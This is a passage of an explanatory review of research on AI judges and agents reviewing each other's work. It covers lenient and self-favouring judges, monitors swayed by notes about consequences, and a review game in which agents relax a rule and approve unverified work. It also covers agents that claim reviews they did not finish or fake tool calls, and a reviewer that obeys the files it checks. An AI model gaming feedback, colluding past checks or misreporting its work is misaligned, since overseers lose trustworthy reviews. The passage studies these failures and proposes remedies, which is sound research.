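People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a preference at all. The paper draws on opinion research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often gave unrelated answers to the same political question a few months apart. Many had never held an opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Others form an opinion during the interview from whatever the question brings to mind, so a new wording can produce a new opinion.

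To see whether this happens in AI training data, the team looked at two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. In one, PRISM, they found 44 cases where the same person had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. The team classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as opinions made up on the spot, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a real but unsettled view.

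In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was. The same person's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The 44 cases can't show how common the problem is, because the team picked them for being inconsistent. The split into types also depends on the team's view of which texts give anyone a reason to have a preference. Boredom would explain the scores for "Hello" just as well. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed attention checks, which makes boredom less likely to explain the whole pattern.

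They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. On the login program, someone who has read the code has a solid reason to prefer attempt A, which fixes the fault, to attempt B, which rewrites the test. Whether an agent should have asked before deleting old files is closer to the kind of question where people improvise an answer.

The most worrying result is that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half did. Leaving out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Adding more annotators of the same kind would not correct this bias. Part of the difference may come from the scale, though, because someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. It is still unknown whether a reward model would improve if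 the inconsistent annotators were left out.

### AI judges approve too much

Good AI judges come close to people on the simple question of whether an agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues tested six judging methods, each with five models, and measured accuracy against labels that students had agreed on after discussion. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. The best result came from a simple method that gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the agent's actions and up to 48 screenshots.

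The students' 88.4% is how often two of them agreed, and either could be wrong, so it doesn't show that the model was more accurate than they were. If the students' mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each student was right about 94% of the time.

AI judges do much worse at finding the faulty step. The best method Zhang and colleagues tested, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step in 24.1% of runs, and no earlier method got above 13.2%. A stronger model might do better.

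Overall accuracy also doesn't show which way a judge errs. If 95 of 100 code changes are sound, a judge that approves everything is 95% accurate but catches none of the five bad ones. A developer needs to know both the share of good work that the judge accepts and the share of bad work that it rejects. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) reports that AI judges tend to do well on the first measure and poorly on the second.

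Judges also tend to be too lenient with agents. In tests of judges that watched agents operate computers, *OSReward* (2026) found three wrong acceptances for every wrong rejection, and about two for the strongest judges. Two thirds of all errors were acceptances of an unfinished task. A few judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, were strict instead. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge that read whole phone-agent runs agreed with people on 89% of 128 tasks. A version that graded the steps separately agreed with people less often, mainly because it was more lenient.

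Judges often get a few graded examples in their prompt, and a developer can accidentally make a judge more lenient by including too many approvals. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this with a judge that graded answers about video clips. With balanced examples, the judge's acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of the human consensus. When most examples were acceptances, the rate rose to 29.5 points above the consensus on one dataset and 19.5 on the other. An equal surplus of rejections left it within 1.5 points of the consensus. The mistake is easy to make when agents mostly do sound work, because the developer will have plenty of approvals to use as examples.

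Other hints can make a judge stricter. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an AI judge had to check whether an agent had sorted some files correctly. The agent had, but the prompt included a claim that an expert had found otherwise. The judge inspected the folders and confirmed that all 21 files were in the right place, but it still marked the requirement as unmet, based on a reading it called "debatable", and gave the run 45%. A reviewer who sees an earlier reviewer's verdict is in a similar position, so a developer who wants an independent second opinion should hide the first one.

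### Good work, a generous judge or favouritism

A model may score its own work highly because the work is good, because it scores everyone generously, or because it favours itself. Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Composition, Not Conversation*. Eleven open models answered questions about pictures in 158,400 conversations, and then every model graded every conversation, producing 1.74 million verdicts. The judges had the correct answer and only had to decide whether the final reply matched it.

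Let s_ij be the share of model i's conversations that judge j accepted. The favouritism of judge j towards model i is what remains after subtracting the model's quality and the judge's generosity:

favouritism_ij = s_ij − (model i's average from all judges) − (judge j's average for all models) + (overall average)

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of its own conversations and 60% of all conversations, while all judges together accept 50% of that judge's conversations and 45% of all conversations. If its acceptance rate depended only on the quality of the conversations and its general leniency, we would expect it to accept 50 + 60 − 45 = 65% of its own, so it favours itself by 5 percentage points.

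The strictest judge accepted 40.4% of the conversations, and the most lenient accepted 72.0% of the same ones. The models' average scores ranged from 33.4% to 62.9%, so the choice of judge affected a score about as much as the choice of model.

All eleven models favoured themselves, by 2.6 points on average. The bias was largest, at 12.9 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model and therefore the one that most needs checking. The other ten averaged about 1.6. The formula doesn't identify the cause. A judge may recognise its own style, or it may make the same mistake when grading as it did when answering. In the second case, it would also favour other models that make similar mistakes.

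AI judges show a similar bias when they grade agents, whose work is very different from answering questions about pictures. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four AI judges graded agents that handled customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to models from its own family. The effect was strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B and much smaller for GPT-5.

*GAUGE* (2026) compares an Anthropic judge, Opus 4.8, with an OpenAI judge, GPT-5.5. The Anthropic judge gave Claude agents higher scores than the OpenAI judge did, and this gap was 0.75 points wider, on a seven-point scale, than the gap for other agents. We can't tell from this comparison which judge is biased. The two judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Favouritism of this size may do little harm when a developer only wants to know which agent is best,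 but it could push bad work over the approval threshold.

A related bias depends on where in a conversation the judge sees the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code patches and computer actions from 0 to 10. The model rated a patch either in a fresh conversation, as if a user had pasted it in, or in the conversation where it had just written it. Automatic tests showed which patches worked.

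In a fresh conversation, the models rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply, and to 92% when the request for a rating came in the next message. Ratings of failing patches rose the most. In a further test, the researchers hid instructions in code comments that led the model to write insecure patches. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch if it rated the patch in the same conversation where it had written it.

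Telling the model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made hardly any difference, and giving it more time to reason also had little effect. A simple remedy is therefore to move the work to a new conversation before asking for a verdict. However, developers have a financial reason to ask in the agent's own session, where a follow-up question can reuse earlier computation.

They may also not notice the problem. Models separated good patches from bad 99% of the time when rating a different model's work in the same format, so a test on stock examples would not have revealed the problem. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple exchanges, and nobody knows how large the effect is after a day of continuous work.

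### Telling a judge what its verdict will cause

A monitor may have information that its alarm will shut an agent down. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such information changes a judge's verdict. Three open models judged whether each of 1,520 answers, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, was safe or unsafe. They judged every answer under four conditions: with no information about consequences, with a note that low scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, with a note that low scores would lead to its permanent removal, and with a note that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users.

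The largest single shift came from the note about millions of users, which made the judge flag fewer answers, though one might expect it to make a judge more careful. On borderline harmful answers to prompts from one safety benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% without a note and 23.3% with this one, a drop of 9.8 points, or about 15 answers out of 150.

The usual effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues' detailed results for the two safety benchmarks compare judgments with and without a note 72 times. With the note, the judge was more lenient in 46 comparisons, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10, and the share of answers flagged as unsafe fell by about 1.6 points on average. The paper's summary gives averages of 2.2 to 3.5 points, which don't match the detailed results. Some of the leniency was an improvement, because the judges also wrongly flagged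 fewer safe answers. The notes probably make these judges slightly more lenient, but the evidence for a large effect comes from a few cases.

The paper's other main claim is that the judges hid the influence. A search of 4,560 written chains of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 found no mention of the consequences. But the search only looked for keywords, including ordinary words such as "production" and "consequence". A few of those should appear by chance in thousands of discussions of harmful answers, so a count of zero suggests a fault in the search. A monitor rarely needs information about what will happen to the agent it flags, so a developer can usually leave that out of the prompt.

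### One text, several readings

The lift controller that locked in its passengers showed that one model can read a rule in two ways. He et al. also measured how often different models disagree. They rewrote 56 rules from a constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 as plain duties, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". Five open models then judged whether the replies in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, the models disagreed in more than 85% of conversations.

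These figures somewhat overstate the problem. Five judges that each independently depart from a common reading 10% of the time would split on 41% of cases. Many of the rules also have little to do with ordinary conversation. A rule about recognising universal equality, for example, is hard to apply to a pancake recipe. In Constitutional AI, the judge has the easier task of choosing which of two replies fits a principle better. Still, the models differed systematically. All five tended to read the rules broadly, but to different degrees, and the tendency varied from rule to rule.

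How broadly a judge reads a rule can decide its verdict on a coding agent. If the rule forbids concealing failures, a judge that reads it narrowly may pass attempt B on the login program, because the report that all tests pass is literally true. Under a broader reading, the rule also covers the rewritten test.

He and colleagues propose two remedies, both borrowed from law. One is to tell every judge how to interpret the rules. They tried 12 instructions modelled on the principles that courts use to interpret statutes, and most reduced disagreement among the five models. The effect varied by rule, and only a few instructions reduced disagreement over the rule about humanity's benefit.

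The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A model proposed small edits, and the team kept those that reduced disagreement among 12 different readings of the rule. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. A rule that replies must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery scored 0.265. The edited rule, that replies "must not promote or condone" them, scored 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule clearly requires less, since a reply that never mentions torture now complies.

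Another edit changed "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and disagreement fell from 0.413 to 0.033. A human reader would struggle to explain why the second version is clearer. All 12 readings came from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, under different instructions, so the edit may suit that model more than it clarifies the rule. He and colleagues also warn that consistent judges aren't necessarily applying the rule as its writers intended.

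A written standard has a great advantage over a labeller's private taste because anyone can read it, argue about it and change it. A developer who finds that judges pass attempt B can add a sentence about rewritten tests and have every judge apply it the same afternoon. Human annotators also interpret words differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean comforting. Each will be consistent, so asking them the same question twice won't reveal the difference.

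That advantage is real, but nobody could have predicted from the wording alone which rules would lead the five models to different verdicts. So people debating a constitution also need to see the judge model's verdicts on actual cases, and new verdicts whenever the developer changes the model.

### What averaging removes

As Condorcet's theorem implies, averaging judgments reduces the effect of independent errors, such as a tired annotator misreading one transcript in twenty. Developers can also make some AI errors cancel out, including those caused by the order in which answers appear. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a very small Qwen model changed its verdict in 32% of cases when two answers swapped places, and the much more accurate MiniMax models did so in 12–15%. Asking in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did, removes most of the harm from this order effect.

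Differences in strictness also cancel out if the panel includes both strict and lenient judges. Sai Teja and colleagues had two people check 400 of the conversations about pictures. A majority vote of the eleven models matched the people's verdict in 96.0% of cases, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. A model's favouritism towards itself also had little effect, because it had only one of the eleven votes.

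Adding copies of the same model to a panel of judges adds little independent judgment, because the copies tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes* estimates the error correlation within a panel of identical judges at 0.94 or more for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax. At 0.7, even a very large panel of MiniMax copies would be equivalent to only about one and a half independent judges.

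Majority voting can also amplify a bias that judges share. Suppose five judges err independently, and each accepts 96% of sound changes but rejects only 30% of flawed ones. A majority vote then rejects 16% of the flawed changes, about half as many as a single judge. *Beyond Consensus* suggests letting a minority veto the work. If two votes out of five are enough to reject a change, the same panel rejects 47% of the flawed changes and 1.5% of the sound ones. But if all five judges miss the same flawed changes, the panel rejects 30% of them under either rule.

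A developer can't tell which of these cases applies from the judges' verdicts alone, because good work and lenient judges can both lead a panel to approve nearly everything. *Beyond Consensus* therefore also fits a correction using examples whose true quality is known. For agents' work, establishing that quality requires hidden tests or close human reading, which takes about half an hour per run.

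## Experiments in which agents grade each other's work

Tests of AI judges usually use a model that has no memory of earlier cases. Agents that review each other's code for days may well remember earlier reviews, and may also learn how their verdicts turned out. Shi, Zhang and Yang built a game to study such agents in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), and two later papers reuse it. In *PROVE*, Luo and colleagues explain the collusion and train a model not to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono tries to undo collusion after it has formed.

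Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each, both solve their own task, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug, and the software logs every tool they use. They then exchange messages, and each gives a verdict on the other's work, ACCEPT or REJECT. An agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete, unedited log.

The log never arrives because each agent can send only five messages of up to 200 characters, and logs are usually between 3,000 and 17,000 characters long. REJECT is therefore the only verdict the rule allows in every episode.

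After the verdicts, the agents see their score and whether each verdict was right, meaning only that it matched the quality of the work, whatever the rule required. Each right verdict earns both agents 10 points. Each agent then writes a private note about what it has learnt, and keeps its notes and the rest of its history for later episodes.

Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs included at least one such episode.

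### How an agent talks itself out of a rule

In one run that Luo and colleagues describe, a Qwen3.6-27B agent rejects Bob's work in episode 2 because the log is missing. Bob's answer was correct, so the feedback marks the rejection as wrong. The agent writes in its note that the log is "impossible to transmit" and decides to interpret the rule as requiring "sufficient evidence". In episode 3, Bob reports a bug, again without the log. The agent acknowledges that the log is missing, recalls that earlier rejections were marked wrong, and accepts the report.

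This sequence is typical. In the transcripts that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When agents that had been rejecting wrote such a note, they accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after any other note. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 97.2% and 0%.

The agents' notes may record their decision to accept each other's work more than they cause it. When Cahyono stopped the rewards and deleted the notes of agents that already accepted each other's work, two of three models kept doing so almost as before. In the third, GPT-6-Luna, mutual acceptance was 66%, compared with 78% when the agents kept their notes.

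### Why better agents face more pressure

Suppose the peer's work is correct with probability p and the log is missing. An agent can expect the following points from its own verdict:

accept: 10p

reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting has the higher expected score whenever p is above one half. The untrained agents in *PROVE* solve about 87% of their tasks (p ≈ 0.87), so accepting is worth 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. Since both verdicts count towards both agents' scores, a pair that follows the rule can expect 2.6 points per episode, while a pair that always accepts can expect 17.4.

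An obvious repair is to charge extra for accepting bad work. Let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one cost 1, with an additional penalty L for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. The expected rewards are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + L)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting is better if 2p > (1 − p)(2 + L), which rearranges to

L < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

For rejecting to be worthwhile, the penalty has to exceed about 11 at p = 0.87, 36 at p = 0.95 and 196 at p = 0.99. A penalty that is high enough for today's agents will therefore be too low once they improve.

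The ten models fit this argument only loosely. The table uses Shi and colleagues' transcripts from the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues kept for testing.

| Model | Own tasks solved | Episodes in which both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 68% |
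| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 56% |

The two columns correlate at 0.46, which could easily be chance with ten models. Gemma and Gemini 3.7 Flash responded in opposite ways to similar pressure, so a model's training evidently matters too.

A developer who pays for reviews wants an approval to carry information, and here it carried none. The percentages published for Luo and colleagues' own run of the untrained model imply that agents accepted 124 of 174 correct pieces of work and 21 of 26 faulty ones, so faulty work was no less likely to pass. The agents were arguably still being sensible, because approving everything is the better policy on average if a bad piece of work costs less than the threshold. In that case, though, the developer could save money by cancelling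 the review.

### Paying for evidence

Luo and colleagues replace the reward for being right with one that depends on whether the reviewer had the log:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Full log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better than accepting however reliable the peer is, because the comparison no longer depends on p. Rejecting everything is still not the best strategy, since a correct verdict based on the log earns 1 and a rejection without it earns 0. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and testing whether at least 99% of them appear in the peer's messages.

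The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each, some with the short message limit and others that allowed the log to be sent. They changed only the reward used to adjust the weights. The agents still saw the original score and were still told that their correct rejections were wrong.

In ten-episode games with new tasks and the short message limit, the share of collusive episodes fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Across both message limits, agents' success rate on their own tasks went from 87.0% to 86.5%. This is not a detectable change, although the uncertainty allows for a loss of about five points. The behaviour also held when the researchers reworded the rule, or halved or doubled the message limit.

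After training, agents still argued against the rule, but less often. After hearing that a rejection was wrong, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. They followed such a note with an acceptance only 9% of the time, down from 72%. In the only collusive episode that remained, one agent rejected seven times and then planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Both agents went back to rejecting in the next episode.

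Each agent is both worker and reviewer, so training it in one role can make it worse at the other. The full method therefore also rewards agents for solving their own tasks. When Luo and colleagues left out that reward, the agents solved 80.8% of their tasks after four rounds of training, compared with 85.8% before training and 86.7% with the full method.

The results are more worrying for games in which the log could be sent. When the full log arrived, the trained model accepted 92.3% of the time, about as often as before. But in 33% of all verdicts, it still accepted without the complete log. This figure falls to 21% under a check that ignores punctuation, because some logs arrived in a slightly different format.

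The trained model also remained poor at catching mistakes. Going by the paper's percentages, it accepted 15 of 28 faulty pieces of work in these games, compared with 18 of 26 for the untrained model. Most of the overall improvement in rejecting faulty work, from 25.0% to 70.4%, comes from games in which the log couldn't arrive and the trained agents rejected nearly everything. The agents learnt to follow the rule but may not have learnt to read a log more critically.

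The trained model colludes less in this game than the larger Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, but the comparison is limited because those models had no training in the game. Nobody knows whether the trained model's behavior would carry over to a different rule. The method also needs a rule that a program can check, such as requiring tests to pass before approval, and not one like "read the change carefully."

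### What keeps it going

Developers may discover the problem only after their agents have been approving each other's work for a while. Cahyono tested what helps at that point, using a shorter version of the game with only code tasks and two messages per agent. He saved the histories of 45 pairs, 15 for each of three models, at their second mutual acceptance. He then resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time. The study has 1,325 runs.

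The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
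| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward starts the collusion, since pairs that never received one never colluded, and memory then keeps it going. In a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could remember only their last five episodes gradually stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory.

Incentives alone don't easily explain the penalty result. Agents lost 10 points for each acceptance without the log. If their peers were right 87% of the time, accepting was now worth an average of −1.3 points and rejecting was worth +1.3. Most agents kept accepting. They had only four episodes to notice, and the score didn't show what the deduction was for. The message that named the violation worked much better for GPT-6-Luna, but much less well for the other two.

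These habits may be easier to break on other tasks. On database questions, announcing the end of the reward reduced GPT-6-Luna's mutual acceptances to one episode in 25, although this test used only five histories.

Replacing one of the two agents didn't stop the other from accepting work without the log. When the reward stopped, the remaining agent still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, depending on the model, while the newcomer never did. When the reward continued, the newcomer soon learnt to do it too.

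Cahyono also tried newcomers running on a different model, and collusion formed again within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. It also formed in 38 of 90 runs when both agents started fresh with the same mix of models, so the experienced agent sped up collusion, but the reward would often have been enough to produce it anyway. Adding a second provider therefore gives little protection when the feedback trains every model towards the same behavior.

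The most reliable remedy was to make it possible to follow the rule. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now be sent, and gave Bob faulty work. After reading the log, Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and two of 45 with Gemini. This worked immediately and needed no penalty or monitor.

That result is much better than in *PROVE*, where reviewers often passed faulty work even when the agents could send their logs. Two differences probably account for much of the gap. First, the untrained agents in *PROVE* delivered their complete logs only half the time, although the message limit allowed it. Second, the faults in *PROVE* were the agents' own mistakes, whereas Cahyono planted the faults in his experiment. A reviewer on the same model may easily spot a planted fault but still repeat a mistake that the model makes naturally.

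### Plans that agents don't carry out

In the review game, agents break a rule without necessarily discussing it. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) looked instead for agents that talk about favouring each other but don't act on it. They gave teams joint tasks, such as dividing up software tickets, and opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members. The prompt gave these two no reason to work against the others.

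An AI judge rated the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. To measure actions, the researchers used regret, which is how many more points an agent could have scored by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same:

advantage of the pair = average regret of the others − average regret of the pair

A positive number means that the pair chose better for themselves than their teammates did.

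Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge's rating by 0.51 points on average. It raised the pair's advantage by 0.31, but the 95% interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on advantage. Eleven of the 19 models gained some advantage, but about half would do so by chance. The paper's headline claim, that most models are prone to collude when they get such a channel, therefore rests mainly on what the models said.

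Even the agents' private messages can be innocent. In one that the paper prints as an example, an agent says which job it wants, recommends another to its partner because of the partner's skills, and suggests they avoid duplicates, as colleagues often do.

GPT-4.1-mini may be a real exception. In a longer test with 50 set-ups, its pairs gained 2.18 points from the private channel. Nakamura and colleagues chose the model for this test because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

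When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint score, 15 of 19 models gained an advantage. But some pairs planned to collude and still chose badly, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they moved first, although better choices were open to them. The researchers attribute this to poor coordination. Poor coordination is less reassuring than restraint would be, because a more capable pair might carry out the same plan.

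A monitor that reads only messages would therefore flag some plans that agents never carry out, and miss pairs that collude without discussing it. It can still be useful. In a test with agents told to collude, a monitor running on the same model as the agents read the private channel and reported any deals it found to the whole team. The pair's advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Whether to call it collusion

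Most agents in the review game made no secret agreement, although the word "collusion" suggests one. Only nine of Cahyono's 45 histories began with an explicit agreement. In one of these, between two Gemini agents, one agent proposed accepting "if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other 36 histories, at least one agent had relaxed the rule by itself. None of the 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs ever made a deal.

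The incentive doesn't require a cooperating peer either, because nothing in the formula for an agent's own verdict depends on what the peer decides about that agent. Luo and colleagues tested this directly by pairing untrained agents with trained ones that nearly always rejected their work. The untrained agents still accepted without the log in 69.0% of their verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, which suggests they weren't accepting work in return for having their own accepted.

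The agents did not hide what they had done. In another of Cahyono's pilots, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the peer's full log had arrived. The truthful answer was "no", and giving it took 10 points from the peer. The agents had accepted the peer's work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. They also rarely accepted work after its author had warned that it might be wrong.

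The agents did reciprocate to some extent, though. After the reward stopped, Gemini agents accepted work in 100% of their verdicts when paired with their old partner, but in only 56% when paired with a newcomer who rejected their work. For GPT-6-Luna agents, the rates were 88% and 73%. The newcomer may have reminded them of the rule, or they may have had less reason to be generous.

Defining collusion by harm doesn't settle whether mutual acceptance in the review game qualifies. Nakamura and colleagues count a group as colluding if it coordinates against the team's objective, and they measure this by how far the team's result falls. Mutual acceptance raises the team's score from 2.6 to 17.4 points per episode, so it counts as harm only if the objective is to follow the rule.

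The rule is also partly to blame. An agent that rejects work is saying that it couldn't verify it, but the feedback treats the verdict as a claim that the work is wrong. An employee in that position could tell a manager that the procedure doesn't work. The game has no third verdict for this, so an agent must either break the rule or appear to make the same mistake every time. Cahyono considers accepting a summary a reasonable adaptation to a rule nobody can follow, and thinks the problem is that agents keep accepting summaries after the reward is gone.

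That is a little too generous to the agents. The prompt told them to maximise their reward while complying with the rule, and they understood the rule well enough to reject work in the first episode. Together they defeated a check they were supposed to carry out, which is collusion in a broad sense, but "approval without checking" describes most of these runs better. Each agent learnt this behaviour from its own feedback, so fixing the feedback or the rule would help, while rotating partners or searching messages for secret deals would do little.

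### What carries over to code review

AI review of AI-written code is already common. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found 248,641 proposed changes that AI products had both written and reviewed. In 208,145 of these, the author and a reviewer were the same product, though not necessarily the same model. These reviews may now carry more authority, because GitHub announced in September 2026 that its Copilot reviewer could now approve changes, according to a notice cited in *Who Approved This?* (2026).

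Unlike Alice and Bob, real reviewers can usually open the files, but they may not do so. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five review tasks, three of them on code. All the files would have fit in each model's context. The researchers checked the tool records and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

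In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the reviewing agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. Claude Fable 5 had the best record, opening every file in 47 of 100 runs.

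During the task, at least, no impossible rule or misleading score pushed these agents to skip files. The review game suggests that they could get worse if they also received feedback on their verdicts. When a reviewer blocks good work, the author complains and the mistake is noticed quickly, but a flaw that the reviewer lets through may go unnoticed for months.

That delay makes the incentive stronger. Suppose agents are right 87% of the time, but whoever grades the reviewers notices only one flaw in three. The work then seems right 95.7% of the time, and the penalty for a bad approval has to exceed 42 instead of 11. On the login program, a reviewer that insists on knowing why attempt B changed a test may be told only that it delayed a change whose tests passed.

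Developers can address this with records they already have. A program could check which files the reviewer opened and which tests it ran, and not count an approval given without these steps. The records have to come from the system because an agent's own account may be wrong. Agents in the July 2026 intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face even faked tool calls in their transcripts.

Starting each review with an empty memory should also help, given the effect of wiping memory in Cahyono's runs. But it won't be enough if the developer later trains the reviewer on whether its verdicts proved right. Like the game's score, that training would reward approvals made without checking, and wiping memory can't undo what the reviewer's weights have learned.

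Making reviewers stricter has its own drawbacks. The game didn't penalize rejection, but a project whose reviewers rejected everything would stop. Reviewers can also agree on a mistaken criticism, as two AI reviewers sometimes did in *CMIP-Forge* (2026), a system whose agents write and review climate analyses. The agent that had written the code then deferred to them and broke a correct program. The reward in *PROVE* wouldn't prevent this, because it requires evidence before an approval but not before a rejection made without the log.

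A reviewer should therefore have to support an objection too, ideally with a test that fails. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), ranks checks by how hard it is for an agent to pass them without being right. Proof checkers come first, followed by tests that run the program. Agreement between agents is near the bottom, just above a model's own judgement, and a longer discussion between agents with the same blind spots may only make them more confident.

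Many projects now include instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave. These files have no tests, and a bad instruction in one can affect every agent that reads it. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers found only 1.3–3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised about such files. This was partly because the reviewing agent loaded the file as instructions to itself, and in several cases it obeyed the rules it was supposed to be checking.

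## Whether models from different providers make different mistakes

A developer who worries that copies of one model share blind spots can use a reviewer model from another company. Software engineers proposed much the same idea in 1978 with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. This makes the system far more reliable, provided the versions fail independently.

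*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that condition. Twenty-seven students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. After each program had passed 200 random test cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

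The programs were good, and six never failed. But two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would have happened 127 times if the programs had failed independently. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Programs from different universities also shared faults. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding.

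Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the old specification to five agent systems running 23 models and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million-case run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected.

One mistake caused most of this. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much too big. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in several agent systems. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least one input, 65% of pairs from the same agent system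 and 55% of pairs from different ones failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues still recommend voting, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Most of that drop comes from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; the other 47 averaged 173. Voting removed the faults specific to individual programs but had almost no effect on the shared fault. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios, but the trios that did fail averaged 416 failures, with a maximum of 419.

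None of the OpenAI Codex programs that passed the screening failed in the main run. A developer who had taken all three versions from OpenAI would have done better than with many trios that mixed providers, but would have needed the reference program to know which provider to pick.

### The same wrong answer

Language models can get the same questions wrong and also choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

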